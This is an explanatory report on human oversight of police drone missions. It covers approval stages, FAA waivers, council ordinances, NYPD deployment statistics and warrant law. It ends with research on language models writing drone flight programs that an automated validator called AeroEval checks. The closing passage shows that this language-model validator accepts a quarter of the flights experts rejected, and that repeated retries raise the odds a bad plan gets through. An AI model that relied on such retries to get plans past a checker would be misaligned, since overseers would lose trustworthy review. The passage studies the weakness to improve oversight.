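# Human oversight of drone missions: who approves the flight, who evaluates it, and who checks the evaluator

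## At which points in a drone mission can a person decide?

A surveillance drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a camera and sends live video to people on the ground. Police and fire departments use drones to search for missing people, record crash scenes and watch crowds. Increasingly, they also run drone as first responder (DFR) programmes, which send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers, often from a fixed dock. Lipton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* that hundreds of US police departments have cleared a necessary hurdle to starting a DFR programme.

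A drone mission is one flight, or a linked set of flights, made for a stated purpose. It runs from the request to the closing of the record and involves at least eight separate decisions. Different people make these decisions using different information, and software now makes some of them, so there is no single answer to whether a human oversees the drone.

### The equipment and the crew

CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 brief for the US National Institute of Justice, describes the usual equipment. The aircraft carries a zoom camera and often a thermal one, and the models police favour have advertised flight times of roughly 40 to 55 minutes. Between flights, a docked drone charges in a box, typically on a roof, that also serves as its launch and landing pad. Control software shows the operator a map, the weather and nearby aircraft. On some systems, the operator can type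 an address or drop a pin and the drone flies there by itself. The software can also connect to computer-aided dispatch, the system in which emergency staff log calls. Video goes to an operations room and to officers in the field. Some systems also have software that detects people or vehicles in the video and can keep the drone tracking one of them.

The crew has five jobs, though one person often holds several. A dispatcher handles the emergency call. A remote pilot flies the drone or watches it fly. Under current US small-drone rules, one person, the remote pilot in command, has final authority and responsibility for the flight. A visual observer watches the sky for other aircraft. An analyst studies the video and tells officers what it shows. A supervisor is responsible for the shift. CJTTEC found that in Miami Beach, a civilian flies the drone and analyses the scene while a police officer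 beside them works the radio.

This division of labour goes back to Chula Vista, California, where police began the first DFR programme in October 2018. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes how such programmes worked five years later. A trained officer indoors, the teleoperator, steered the drone and its camera. The remote pilot in command stood on the launch roof with a controller, ready to take over if, for example, a low-flying helicopter appeared outside the camera's view. Observers also watched the airspace. These rooftop crews were the most expensive part of a programme and were not always practical. In Clovis, California, where the roof could reach 110 degrees Fahrenheit in summer, heat and staffing problems led the police to put theirs on hold.

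Docks and airspace sensors have since replaced much of the rooftop crew. *Drone as First Responder*, Saggiomo's 2026 slide deck from the Las Vegas police, lists 12 dock locations, 38 remotely flown drones, 16 pilots and two supervising sergeants. The department's drones made 10,564 flights in 2025, about 29 a day, up from 2,080 in 2023.

Pre-programming also moved some decisions earlier. A pilot who flies by hand chooses the height, route and camera angle during the flight. In Omaha, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, a drone sent to gunfire climbs to 200 feet and flies to the location autonomously, so someone chose the height and the use of autonomous flight long before the call. The Boston Police Department (2026) has also preset the camera to face the horizon on the way out and tilt down on arrival. King and colleagues found that some departments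 in 2023 let the teleoperator decide when recording began. Boston's rule takes one choice away from the person at the controls, and is probably better for the people under the flight path.

### Eight decisions

CJTTEC divides a response into five stages: triage, deploy, monitor and inform, return, and document. Some stages contain more than one decision. Two other decisions, the permission before the response and the audit that may follow it, fall outside these stages.

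| Decision point | What someone decides | Who decides | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the programme | Whether a department may fly this way at all, and for what purposes | The aviation regulator, for air safety; police leaders and lawmakers, for purposes | An application, a draft policy, airspace maps |
| Request for the flight | Whether this incident merits a drone | Dispatcher, officer or DFR staff; a judge, where the law demands a warrant | The caller's words or a sensor alert, the type of call, the address |
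| Check of the plan | Whether the drone can go there safely and within policy | Pilot or drone unit, with software | Weather, airspace limits, range, battery |
| Launch | Whether to go now | Remote pilot, or an automatic trigger | The alert and a map |
| Supervision in flight | Whether to continue, divert, take over or recall | Remote pilot | Live video, the drone's position, traffic warnings |
| Interpretation | What the camera shows and what officers should do about it | Pilot, analyst, responding officers | An overhead picture, software flags, radio reports |
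| Post-flight evaluation | Whether the flight followed policy and served its purpose | Usually a supervisor in the same agency | Flight log, video, software outputs |
| Audit | Whether the agency's evaluations are sound and complete | Someone outside the evaluating unit | Whatever records the agency kept and will hand over |

The permission at the top of the table covers flights that nobody has planned yet. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a department a waiver, which lets it depart from a standard flight rule, usually for many flights over a set period. The most important waiver for docked drones allows flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the pilot cannot see the aircraft with the naked eye. A general rule for such flights is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that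 it was still under federal review.

Requesting, checking and launching a drone can take seconds or much longer. According to CJTTEC, a communications operator in Brookhaven, Georgia, listens to the emergency call live and runs through a mental checklist that covers the type of call, officer safety, whether the drone has a line of sight and whether it would arrive first. If the checks support a launch, the operator asks a rooftop pilot to send the drone, which is often overhead within 70 seconds. New York uses a slower process for non-emergencies, set out in the NYPD's published drone policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). An executive in the department's technical unit decides whether to deploy, and the unit's staff then check policy, weather, airspace and safety. Any disagreement goes to the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer.

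The best-known example of a person getting something right comes from the interpretation stage. In 2019, Chula Vista police sent a drone to a report of a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. The teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with the object and told the officers on their way, who approached without drawing their weapons. King and colleagues reasonably cite this as a case for DFR. But the teleoperator caught the caller's mistake, which doesn't show that a person watching the screen would catch a mistake by the drone's own software. King and colleagues also note that the evidence for DFR's benefits is largely anecdotal, with little hard data, and that third-party research is needed.

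### A drone that answers a gunshot alert

One kind of mission complicates nearly every row of the table. Acoustic sensors pick up a bang, and the detection system locates it and issues an alert. The alert triggers a docked drone, which flies to the spot. The drone's software flags a person moving away, and the drone follows. A pilot in an operations room watches the video and passes the person's position to officers on the ground. Afterwards the drone returns to its dock and uploads its recordings.

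Every step in that sequence exists somewhere, at least as a product. SoundThinking (2025), the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, advertises a drone that launches automatically when an alert comes in. CJTTEC lists automatic launch as one of three ways to deploy, along with launch by a pilot on site or elsewhere, and gives gunshot detection as the usual trigger. It also describes software, Aerodome, that can assess whether an emergency call merits a drone and then launch the nearest one. NYPD allows its drones to use object recognition to track a person or vehicle during a pursuit. A commercial system described in Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Drone & Gunshot Detection System Enhances Public Safety Response* comes closest to the whole sequence. Its software screens out false alarms, a drone leaves its launch tube in under ten seconds, and onboard software identifies humans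 in the picture.

Accounts of actual police use are more cautious about automatic launch. In Omaha, a pilot launches the drone about 20 seconds after the alert. In Las Vegas, the alert reaches the drone pilots as a marker on a map. Pueblo, Colorado, has connected its detector to its drones, but SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration* says the drones will launch automatically only once the link is "fully operational". Boston's announcement says its drones launch "within seconds" of an alert, but does not specify who or what gives the command. Fully automatic launch is already on sale, but it is best treated as a near prospect rather than normal practice.

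Even so, a person is involved near the start of the chain. NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026) sets out the steps in New York. At least three sensors must register a gunshot-like sound. They send the time, the location and a clip of the sound, with one second of audio on either side, to the company's review centre, where an analyst judges whether it was gunfire or something like a firework or a backfiring car. If the analyst thinks it may be gunfire, an alert appears at NYPD's operations desk, and someone there notifies the communications section. That section creates a dispatch event by hand, and a dispatcher assigns a patrol unit.

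In the New York sequence, the analyst decides whether a sound was gunfire, and police staff can still decide whether a drone should fly over the street it came from. If the alert goes directly to the dock, the analyst's answer also determines whether the drone flies. The analyst works for a vendor, has heard a few seconds of audio, and may know nothing about the weather, the neighbourhood or what else the drone could be doing.

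### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers classify automated systems by the role a person has in their decisions. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot take a step until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the system takes the step and nobody can stop it in time.

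These labels fit individual steps much better than whole missions, and all three apply to the gunshot mission. An analyst has to confirm the sound before any alert goes out, so a human is in the loop at that step. If the alert then launches the drone in under ten seconds, even a pilot on duty with a cancel button will hardly have read the alert before takeoff, so the human is out of the loop for the launch. Once the drone is flying, the pilot can divert it or call it back, which puts a human on the loop. Officers on the ground decide whether to stop the person the drone has followed, and that step cannot happen without them. A department could therefore truthfully say that this mission has a human in the loop, even though the drone launches without one.

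The tracking step is the hardest to classify. NYPD requires that autonomous features run "under the supervision of the UAS pilot" (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is the official term for a drone), which is on-the-loop language. How effective that supervision is depends on what the pilot can tell from the screen and how many drones the pilot is watching. In Omaha, one pilot may operate up to four. A flag from software that identifies humans shows only that a person is in the picture, not that the person fired a gun. Someone hurrying away from gunfire may be the shooter, a witness or a victim looking for help, and from above they can look much alike. If the pilot lets the drone keep following whomever the software picked, the department is tracking someone whom no person decided to track.

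### Four jobs under one name

"Human oversight" covers at least four kinds of work. An approver accepts or rejects a programme or mission before it goes ahead, based only on forecasts. A supervisor watches the mission as it happens and has seconds to change it. An evaluator judges the plan before the flight, or the conduct and results afterwards, when there is time and a full recording but nothing can be undone. An auditor from outside the evaluating unit checks whether its evaluations can be trusted. Doing one of these jobs well does little to make up for the lack of another. For example, a careful approver cannot see what the camera will find, and an attentive pilot does not know whether last month's flights followed the policy.

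Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners about AI in software engineering and concluded that a single maturity scale hid most of what mattered. They score the authority an organisation gives its AI separately from its assurance methods, the traceability of its work, its governance and its human oversight, and they suggest that problems arise when authority exceeds the other four. This is a hypothesis still to be tested, and it concerns software, but it fits the drone case well. Automatic launch gives the system more authority, so logging and human review have to be strong enough to match.

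New York's rules show how approving a drone flight and checking that approval can become less separate. Under NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a commanding officer, executive officer or duty captain decided on each deployment and had to request the drone from the technical unit, whose staff checked the request. Only that unit flew the drones, which used no video analytics, and it logged each flight with the names of the pilot and the member who authorised it. The 2026 policy lets trained and certified staff outside the unit fly, and lets officers request a drone for any public safety incident or emergency. For non-emergencies, the executive who decides now belongs to the technical unit, so its staff check a decision made by one of their own superiors.

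The old log recorded which member authorised the flight, which gave an evaluator somebody to question. When a sensor alert launches the drone, it is not obvious whose name belongs there. Written rules also don't establish what happens in practice. The city's Department of Investigation (DOI) found that NYPD's published policies did not fully and accurately describe how the department used its drones.

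## Who approves a drone mission before it flies?

Before a docked drone can respond to a gunshot alert in a US city, the FAA must waive the rule that keeps drones within their pilots' sight. The city council may also have to vote for the drone programme. The police department's own policy must allow flights to gunfire, and in some states officers usually need a judge's warrant before they use a drone to gather evidence. Once these requirements are met, a person decides whether to launch the particular flight, unless the launch is automatic.

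These approvers assess different things. The FAA checks whether the drone might hit a helicopter, and it will grant a waiver without considering whether police should be filming the street below. A council might reject a programme for other reasons, even if its safety record is perfect. A department can therefore hold every permission it needs without any one person or body having reviewed the mission as a whole.

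### Could the flight hurt anyone?

The FAA focuses on preventing collisions, in the air and with people on the ground. When it wrote the current small-drone rule in 2016, it declined to cover privacy because it considered the issue outside its safety remit. The New York City Department of Investigation (2024) reports in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* that, under federal rules, police need special permission to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight, from a moving vehicle, over moving vehicles, over people for a sustained period, in certain airspace, or at night without anti-collision lights. A drone launched from a dock and flown across a city could easily break several of these rules on one trip.

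A department that wants to fly this way applies to the FAA for a certificate of waiver or authorization (COA). The department describes the operation, and FAA staff review it and answer within 60 days, sometimes adding conditions. If none of the department's waivers covers an urgent mission, the department can ask for faster approval of that one operation. New York, for example, might do this to protect a presidential visit.

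DOI describes three waivers that the New York police held in late 2024. The first covered extreme emergencies in which someone's life was at risk. The drone could go out of sight if it stayed within 1,500 feet of the pilot, no more than 50 feet above the nearest obstacle and no more than 400 feet to the side of it. Planes and helicopters rarely fly that close to buildings. The second waiver covered public safety missions more broadly. The pilot or an observer had to be able to see for two miles around the drone, and the route had to stay clear of highly congested areas. Both of these waivers ran for two years.

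The third waiver, which took effect in September 2024, let the department fly without a visual observer. Until then, an officer from the local precinct had to stand on the roof and watch the sky during each DFR flight, while a pilot at a police base in Queens flew the drone. NYPD officials told DOI that they were still using observers, and by 12 December DOI had not received a copy of the waiver.

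The FAA agreed to let the police choose when to do without the observer. This matters for air safety because the observer was the one person who could see and hear a helicopter coming. It makes little difference to oversight of the surveillance, because an officer watching the sky from a roof doesn't know what the camera is filming.

In April 2025 the FAA made it much quicker to get a waiver. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the FAA had granted 976 drone-as-first-responder (DFR) waivers between 2018 and that month. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained one under the new process. The rate rose from about 12 a month to about 100, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figure counts waivers and the later one counts agencies. Many of the agencies with new waivers have not started a programme.

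A faster review isn't necessarily worse, because after several hundred similar applications a regulator should know which conditions keep drones away from planes and can reasonably stop treating every department as a new case. EFF's figures cover only approvals, so they can't show whether the FAA's scrutiny has weakened. Judging that would require knowing how many applications the FAA refuses and how often the drones have accidents or near misses.

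Faster FAA waivers probably matter more to city councils than to pilots. When a waiver took months, a police chief who had already chosen a drone had to wait, and the council could use that time to ask what the drone was for. Nobody designed the delay for this purpose, and the FAA has no duty to preserve it, but councils that relied on it now have to act earlier.

### The proposed Part 108 rule

In August 2025, the FAA proposed replacing much of this case-by-case approval with a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight.

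Under the current small-drone rule, the remote pilot in command is responsible for the flight. The proposal would move that responsibility to the operator, the company or other organisation that the FAA has authorised to fly. The operator would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee its flights and staff. Flight coordinators would watch the flights and intervene where the aircraft's design allowed it. Neither job would require an FAA pilot certificate, so the operator would have to make sure its people were properly trained. Smaller and less risky operations would need a permit, while larger ones would need a certificate and a formal system for managing safety.

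A person watching several drones fly themselves did not write the navigation software or set the maintenance schedule, and has only a few commands available if something goes wrong. The organisation controls all of those things, so it makes sense to hold it responsible. But naming the organisation as "the operator" does little to identify who decided on a given flight.

It is still unclear whether the final rule will keep these roles. The FAA sent the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 8 December that it was still under review.

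The public dispute has mostly been about right of way between drones and other aircraft. Ryan explains that under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, though not near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. That seems safer, since pilots can hardly give way to a small drone they haven't seen. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, is pressing for the rule's publication and wants it to explain how existing waiver holders would move to the new system, a question that now matters to more than a thousand police, fire and other emergency agencies.

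### How Europe scores the risk

European regulators ask the same safety question but require applicants to explain more of their reasoning. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The applicant first describes the operation, then scores the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. In the current version, a drone less than a metre across, flying at up to 25 metres per second over a city district with 20,000 residents per square kilometre, scores 6. A well-tested parachute might lower the score to 5.

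The next step is to rate the chance of meeting another aircraft, from *a* (negligible) to *d* (high). Low-level airspace over a city typically gets a *c*. A table then combines the ground score and the air rating into one of six assurance levels. For example, a ground score of 5 and an air rating of *c* give level IV. The level determines how much evidence the applicant must supply about matters such as crew training, maintenance, the reliability of the drone's design and its ability to stay inside the planned area. At low levels the applicant can often simply declare that it meets a requirement. At higher levels it needs test results, and as the levels rise further, someone independent has to check them.

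This gives an evaluator much more information than a list of conditions does. If the drone later crashes, someone can see which estimate was wrong. However, European police may never have to fill in the forms, because EU aviation law exempts police flights unless a member state chooses to apply it to them. A force uses SORA only where national rules or its own policy require it.

Like the FAA, SORA does not assess surveillance. A drone filming a demonstration tends to get a higher risk rating than one filming an empty field, but only because it could fall on the crowd.

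### Should the city have the programme at all?

Only the federal government can regulate US airspace, but a city can decide what its own police buy and do. Several city councils did so in 2026, and Nashville's went furthest.

Nashville police began a drone-as-first-responder (DFR) trial on 26 May with three drones made by Skydio, a Californian company. DroneXL (2026) reports that the trial was to last 30 to 45 flight days and cover a two-mile radius around one precinct. The council had not voted on it. Police said a legal exemption made a vote unnecessary, but a council member and community organisers thought the police were bending the rules. A critical post by readrichtext, *MNPD Launches Unauthorized 'Trial' With War Drone Manufacturer Skydio*, argues that the city's code required both a council resolution and a public hearing, and notes that the city had held a hearing in January for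 just 15 fixed cameras. That comparison is awkward for the police whatever the exemption means, because a drone can film everything those cameras can and can also move.

The council closed the gap on 1 September. According to Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1498* (2026), a summary of the new ordinance, police now need council approval for any continuing or pilot programme. They may use drones as first responders only in specific emergencies, such as active shootings, hostage situations and searches for missing people. The camera may be on only at the scene of the call. The ordinance also bans facial recognition and any drone that a contractor operates, or that runs autonomously, on the city's behalf. A drone that launched automatically in response to every gunshot alert would almost certainly be illegal in Nashville, even with a valid FAA waiver.

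The Minneapolis council rejected a contract with Skydio for a police drone program before the program had started (Thompson, *Minneapolis council rejects Skydio contract for 'drones as first responder' program*, 16 July 2026). The contract offered a free 75-day trial with drones based at a fire station. The vote was 6–6, which was not enough to pass it, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). Residents had submitted 165 pages of written testimony. A free trial can avoid the budget vote that normally brings a purchase to a council's attention, but in Minneapolis the contract still needed approval.

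In St. Paul, police wanted to seek $200,000 in federal money to expand a drone programme they had run with Skydio aircraft since 2023. The city council withdrew the grant request on 9 September, but the existing drones kept flying. MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026) reports that members would not support an expansion until police had answered their questions. A council that can only refuse money for expansion has less power than one that approves the programme itself, and it may never get a clear vote on what its police already do.

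Residents of St. Paul complained that nobody had consulted them, and that Skydio also supplies US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Many of the objections there, like these, had little to do with how well flights are overseen. Voters can legitimately care about both issues, and only an elected body is in a position to weigh them, but its vote does not test whether a pilot will follow the wrong person.

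Other councils agreed to police drone programmes. The New Orleans City Council's *City Council Regular Meeting Summary* (2026) records that the council approved money in June for a programme in the French Quarter. In August, the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drone operations, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). In November, Birmingham, Alabama, moved ahead with a programme to give officers information while they are on their way to emergency calls, according to BirminghamWatch's *City Council advances drone program to aid Birmingham Police responses* (2026). Approving drones and requiring regular reports, as New Orleans did, makes sense for a council that is unsure, because it can compare later flights with the reasons police gave for wanting the drones.

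A 2021 California law, AB 481, treats police drones as military equipment. Before police acquire them, the local governing body, such as a city council, must vote in public to approve a policy for their use. The governing body must find, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety, and it must review the policy every year. The law applies to gifts as well as purchases. A City of Fresno resolution asked the council to approve three DFR drones, one of them funded by up to $205,000 in donations from a police foundation.

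New York City relies on disclosure instead. Under its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, NYPD must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology, such as drones. The public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner, who runs the department, must consider the comments but decides whether to act on them before issuing the final policy.

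### What the department's own policy permits

Once a programme exists, the department's policy determines which missions a supervisor may approve. NYPD's 2023 drone policy listed purposes including search and rescue, recording crash and crime scenes, searching for evidence in hard-to-reach places, watching traffic and crowds at large events, and helping at hostage scenes. A catch-all clause also allowed flights for public safety, emergencies and other situations if the Chief of Department or a designee approved.

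Some clause like this is probably unavoidable, because nobody can list every reason a city might need a drone. A city shouldn't have to ground its drones during a flood because its policy doesn't mention floods. But the clause is supposed to cover what the list missed, so it should account for a small share of flights if the list is good.

DOI published the number of deployments under each purpose. None fell under the catch-all from 2019 to 2021. The table below shows how often it was used after that. The table excludes training and testing flights, and its percentages are calculated from DOI's counts.

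| | 2022 | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments, excluding training and testing | 34 | 453 | 2,746 |
| Logged as drone as first responder | no such category | none recorded | 1,715 |
| Logged under the catch-all | 5 | 387 | 817 |
| Catch-all as a share of all these deployments | 15% | 85% | 30% |
| Catch-all share with DFR left out | 15% | 85% | 79% |

(DOI's printed total for 2023 is 24 lower than the sum of its categories, apparently because it omits one of the training rows. That makes no difference here.)

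In 2023 the catch-all category covered about six of every seven operational flights. Its share fell sharply in 2024 only because the new DFR programme had its own category and flew more than everything else combined. Outside that programme, the catch-all still covered almost four flights in five, and its use rose from about 32 flights a month to about 91.

The figures don't show whether the Chief of Department approved hundreds of exceptional requests without scrutiny. The policy let the chief hand the decision to a designee, and the counts don't record who approved each request, when they did so or how many requests they refused. An approver who rejected another 800 requests would be a serious check on the use of drones, but the published figure would be the same 817 if the approver had accepted every request without reading it.

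Routine patrols may also explain the total. By 2024 New York police were flying regular afternoon patrols to find teenagers riding on top of subway trains, and patrols over beaches to look for sharks and dangerous currents. Neither fits the named purposes well, so many of these flights probably went into the catch-all, although DOI does not say where police logged them. If so, someone may have approved each patrol programme once, while the log counted every flight. There would then have been far fewer exceptional decisions than the total suggests. But police would also have been running routine programmes under a heading written for exceptions, without the scrutiny that "approval" or a place on the public list implies.

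The best way to choose between these readings would be to check the individual deployment records, but NYPD gave DOI those records for only one bureau. The counts do support the narrower conclusion that, by 2023, New York drone missions outside DFR were usually recorded under the exception. The department's 2026 policy nearly made that practice official by letting officers request a drone for any public safety incident or emergency. This is at least more honest than a list of narrow purposes that most flights don't fit, but it means the list now restricts much less.

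### When a judge has to agree

Unlike most of these approvers, a judge considering a warrant is both outside the police and focused on one particular investigation. But US constitutional law often doesn't require a judge's approval. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that police in a plane at 1,000 feet needed no warrant to look into a fenced backyard, because any member of the public flying over could have seen the same thing. *Florida v. Riley* (1989) reached the same result for a helicopter at 400 feet, though no opinion won a majority.

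In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), however, the Court held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house, because the device was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. Many police drones carry both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Whoever approves a launch cannot know whether a pilot following a suspect past a row of houses will switch to the thermal camera and turn a flight that needs no warrant into one that does.

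The length of surveillance also matters. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against a programme in which planes photographed most of the city throughout the day, because police could use the stored images to reconstruct people's movements. A ten-minute drone flight to a robbery looks much more like the plane flight in *Ciraolo*. It is less clear how a court should treat a city with a dozen drone docks, dozens of flights a day and an archive of the video, since each flight may be lawful even if the whole archive reveals a great deal about someone.

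Some states are stricter. Alaska's supreme court held in *State v. McKelvey* (2024) that the state constitution requires a warrant before officers use a zoom lens from the air to study the land around a home. A Florida statute generally bars police from using drones to gather evidence without a warrant. Its exceptions include imminent danger to life, the search for a missing person and the need to stop a suspect from escaping, which would cover many drone-as-first-responder (DFR) flights. An officer therefore often has to decide whether a flight needs a warrant, and a court reviews that decision only if a case reaches it.

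The EU's AI Act requires prior approval for a much narrower activity. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems, including those on drones, to identify people at a distance in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Even in these cases, national law must allow the practice, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use.

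In a justified emergency, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. This is a sensible way to handle urgent cases, because police who ask late risk losing everything they collected.

But the rule covers identification, and a drone can follow someone without identifying them. The tracking software in the gunshot mission hasn't matched a face or any other bodily feature to a name, so Article 5 would not require authorisation.

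### How much time does approval cost?

Police can reasonably object that approving flights one at a time would delay the drones. In Brookhaven, Georgia, the drone is often overhead within 70 seconds. If the operator had to spend two minutes reaching a commander first, the same response would take more than three minutes, and a patrol car might already have arrived. According to DOI, an NYPD official said after a Brooklyn carnival weekend in 2023 that drone teams had made it possible to get a drone over a shooting within 25 seconds. At that speed, the meaningful approval has to come earlier, when someone decides to station the teams there and tells them what they may respond to.

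Nashville police have offered an example from their drone trial. A mother had refused to hand over her five-month-old son after a court order, and a relative later reported that she had come to their home. NewsChannel 5 reports that police sent a drone to monitor the house until officers arrived. The baby was safe, and police took the mother into custody. The relative had already told police where she was, so they used the drone to keep watch rather than to find her. A minute's delay to get a signature could have mattered only if she had left in that minute, though police would understandably not want to take that risk.

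Most calls are not emergencies. EFF cites an analysis of flights in Chula Vista which found that drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. Emergencies justify quick launches, but a supervisor could take two minutes to consider whether to send a drone to a noise complaint, and the delay would not harm the neighbours.

A standing approval can be both fast and narrow. NewsChannel 5's *Police drone bill advances in Nashville amid debate over surveillance* lists the proposed exceptions to council approval: active shooters, hostage situations, active searches for missing people and states of emergency declared by the mayor. A pilot can check a call against this short list in a few seconds. The final ordinance's rule on keeping the camera off until the drone reaches the scene adds no delay and avoids filming people who live along the route.

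A short list of categories will sometimes exclude a flight that nearly everyone would have wanted. The baby's case, for example, is borderline. He was the subject of a court order, but police had a good idea of where he was after the relative's call, so "active search" is a generous description. Police facing such cases will either read the categories broadly or ask for a catch-all. A catch-all is better if someone has to sign off on each use and explain it afterwards, as the AI Act requires in urgent cases. New York's clause also required approval, but outsiders couldn't tell from the published totals whether that approval was a meaningful check.

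Even a well-written list depends on someone putting the call in the right category. A narrow standing approval for armed suspects would rightly have allowed the flight to the Chula Vista taco shop, given what police knew, even though there turned out to be no gun. But whether a flight counts as a type of mission the council, the chief and the public agreed to can then depend on what a frightened caller says or how a loud bang is classified.

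## Can software check a mission plan before a person approves it?

A standing approval specifies which calls justify a drone, but not where the drone flies, how it searches, or when it switches from searching to following someone. An operator can plan a flight to one address by dropping a pin on a map, but searching a park for a missing child takes a longer plan. Researchers now use language models, the software behind chatbots, to write such plans from a few sentences.

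Few drone developers have deployed language models yet. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 52 drone developers in 15 countries, of whom 59.6% had never tried to use a language model in a drone project. About 19% of teams had deployed one, which appears to mean 4 of the 21 respondents who had tried. Most developers (82.7%) preferred a model that assists the drone's existing controls to one that flies the drone directly.

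### From a written request to a flight program

*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) describes a system that translates a user's request into a drone program. A user might ask for a delivery to three addresses, with the drone descending to one metre and hovering for ten seconds at each, and returning early if the battery runs low. AeroGen adds what the user left out: the commands the drone accepts, its speed and battery life, the image-recognition software available, and a description of the area with its obstacles, flight corridors and height limits. A language model then writes Python code that flies the route, runs the camera and reacts to what the image-recognition software finds.

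Some requests spell out the steps, while others give only a goal. If the user asks for a drone to search for a person in a high-visibility vest, the model has to choose the search pattern and write the rule that switches the drone from searching to tracking.

A mission program can run without an error and still be wrong. It may send the drone through a building, leave wide strips of the search area unfilmed, or keep searching after the camera has detected the person. Python will report a missing bracket, but it can't detect a building between two waypoints, because the building isn't in the program.

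These mistakes were common when the model received only the request. With no other information, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 35% of simple navigation tasks. It failed every time on what Astu and Simmhan call analytical missions, which combine flying with filming, searching or inspecting.

### AeroEval's checks, step by step

AeroEval, a system published in October 2026, tests such programs before they reach a drone. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, set out this sequence:

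1. A parser checks that the program is valid Python.
2. AeroEval checks the program's calls to the drone's interface. Ordinary code looks for commands that don't exist, and a language model judges whether the calls come in a workable order.
3. A language model compares the program with the request. It might find that a delivery program skips an address or never returns to the depot.
4. If the program passes, it flies a simulated drone, and the simulator records the path and any events along the way.
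5. AeroEval judges that path. For a navigation task with one correct route, ordinary code checks that the drone made the right number of waypoints and came within two metres of each. A search can have many good routes, so a language model reads the list of positions, headings and hover times next to a written description of the area. It then decides whether the drone avoided obstacles, covered the ground and reacted properly to what it found.
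6. After any failure, the model that wrote the program receives a diagnosis and writes a new version. The new version starts again at step 1, since a corrected route may come with a broken command.
7. When the retry budget runs out, AeroEval refers the mission to a person. The main experiments allowed 15 programs per run.

CLG, an earlier system that already used simulator results to correct its programs, completed 11 of 20 navigation tasks alone and 19 with AeroEval. With AeroEval, it completed all nine tasks it had failed alone but failed one it had completed, which involved flying a square at a set height and heading.

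Astu and colleagues ran each analytical mission ten times to compare a single attempt by AeroGen with the full cycle of checks and retries.

| Mission | Successes in one attempt | Successes with AeroEval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to several addresses | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Film a farm from its boundary | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Follow and inspect a cable | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Find and inspect radio towers | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
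| Search for a person and follow them | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

The checks on the program and the checks on its simulated flight caught different mistakes. With only the program checks, 44% of runs succeeded. The 28 failures were eight of the ten delivery runs, which hit a building, all ten farm surveys, which started from the wrong edge, and all ten tower inspections, which flew at the wrong height or left gaps between passes. With only the simulated flight checks, 56% succeeded, and four of the ten search-and-track runs contained invalid commands. With both, 88% succeeded.

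The exact size of that gain is doubtful. This comparison allowed only four programs per run, yet the full system scored the same 88% as it did with 15. Successful tower inspections in the main experiment needed about 11 programs each on average, so four seems too few. Whatever the exact gain, there is still good reason to use both checks, because 151 programs in that experiment passed every check on their text and 103 of them then failed in simulation. A person who approved missions by reading the code would probably have missed many of the same faults.

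### How good is an accepted plan?

In these figures, a run counts as a success when AeroEval accepts the program. For the analytical missions, that means a language model judged the simulated flight good enough. How many of the 44 successful plans are good therefore depends on how often AeroEval accepts a bad one.

Astu and colleagues compared the trajectory validator's verdicts with those of experts on 15 simulated flights. The validator accepted all three flights that the experts had approved, but also three of the 12 they had rejected, a wrong-acceptance rate of 25%. With only 12 rejected flights in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 53%. When the researchers ran the validator three times on each flight, it gave the same verdict every time for 14 of the 15. This suggests that its verdicts vary little between runs, but not that they are accurate, since it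 could repeat the same mistake each time.

Retries give the model more chances to write a good plan, but they also make the validator more likely to accept a bad one. Suppose the validator has a 25% chance of passing any bad plan, independently each time. If the model writes four bad plans in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

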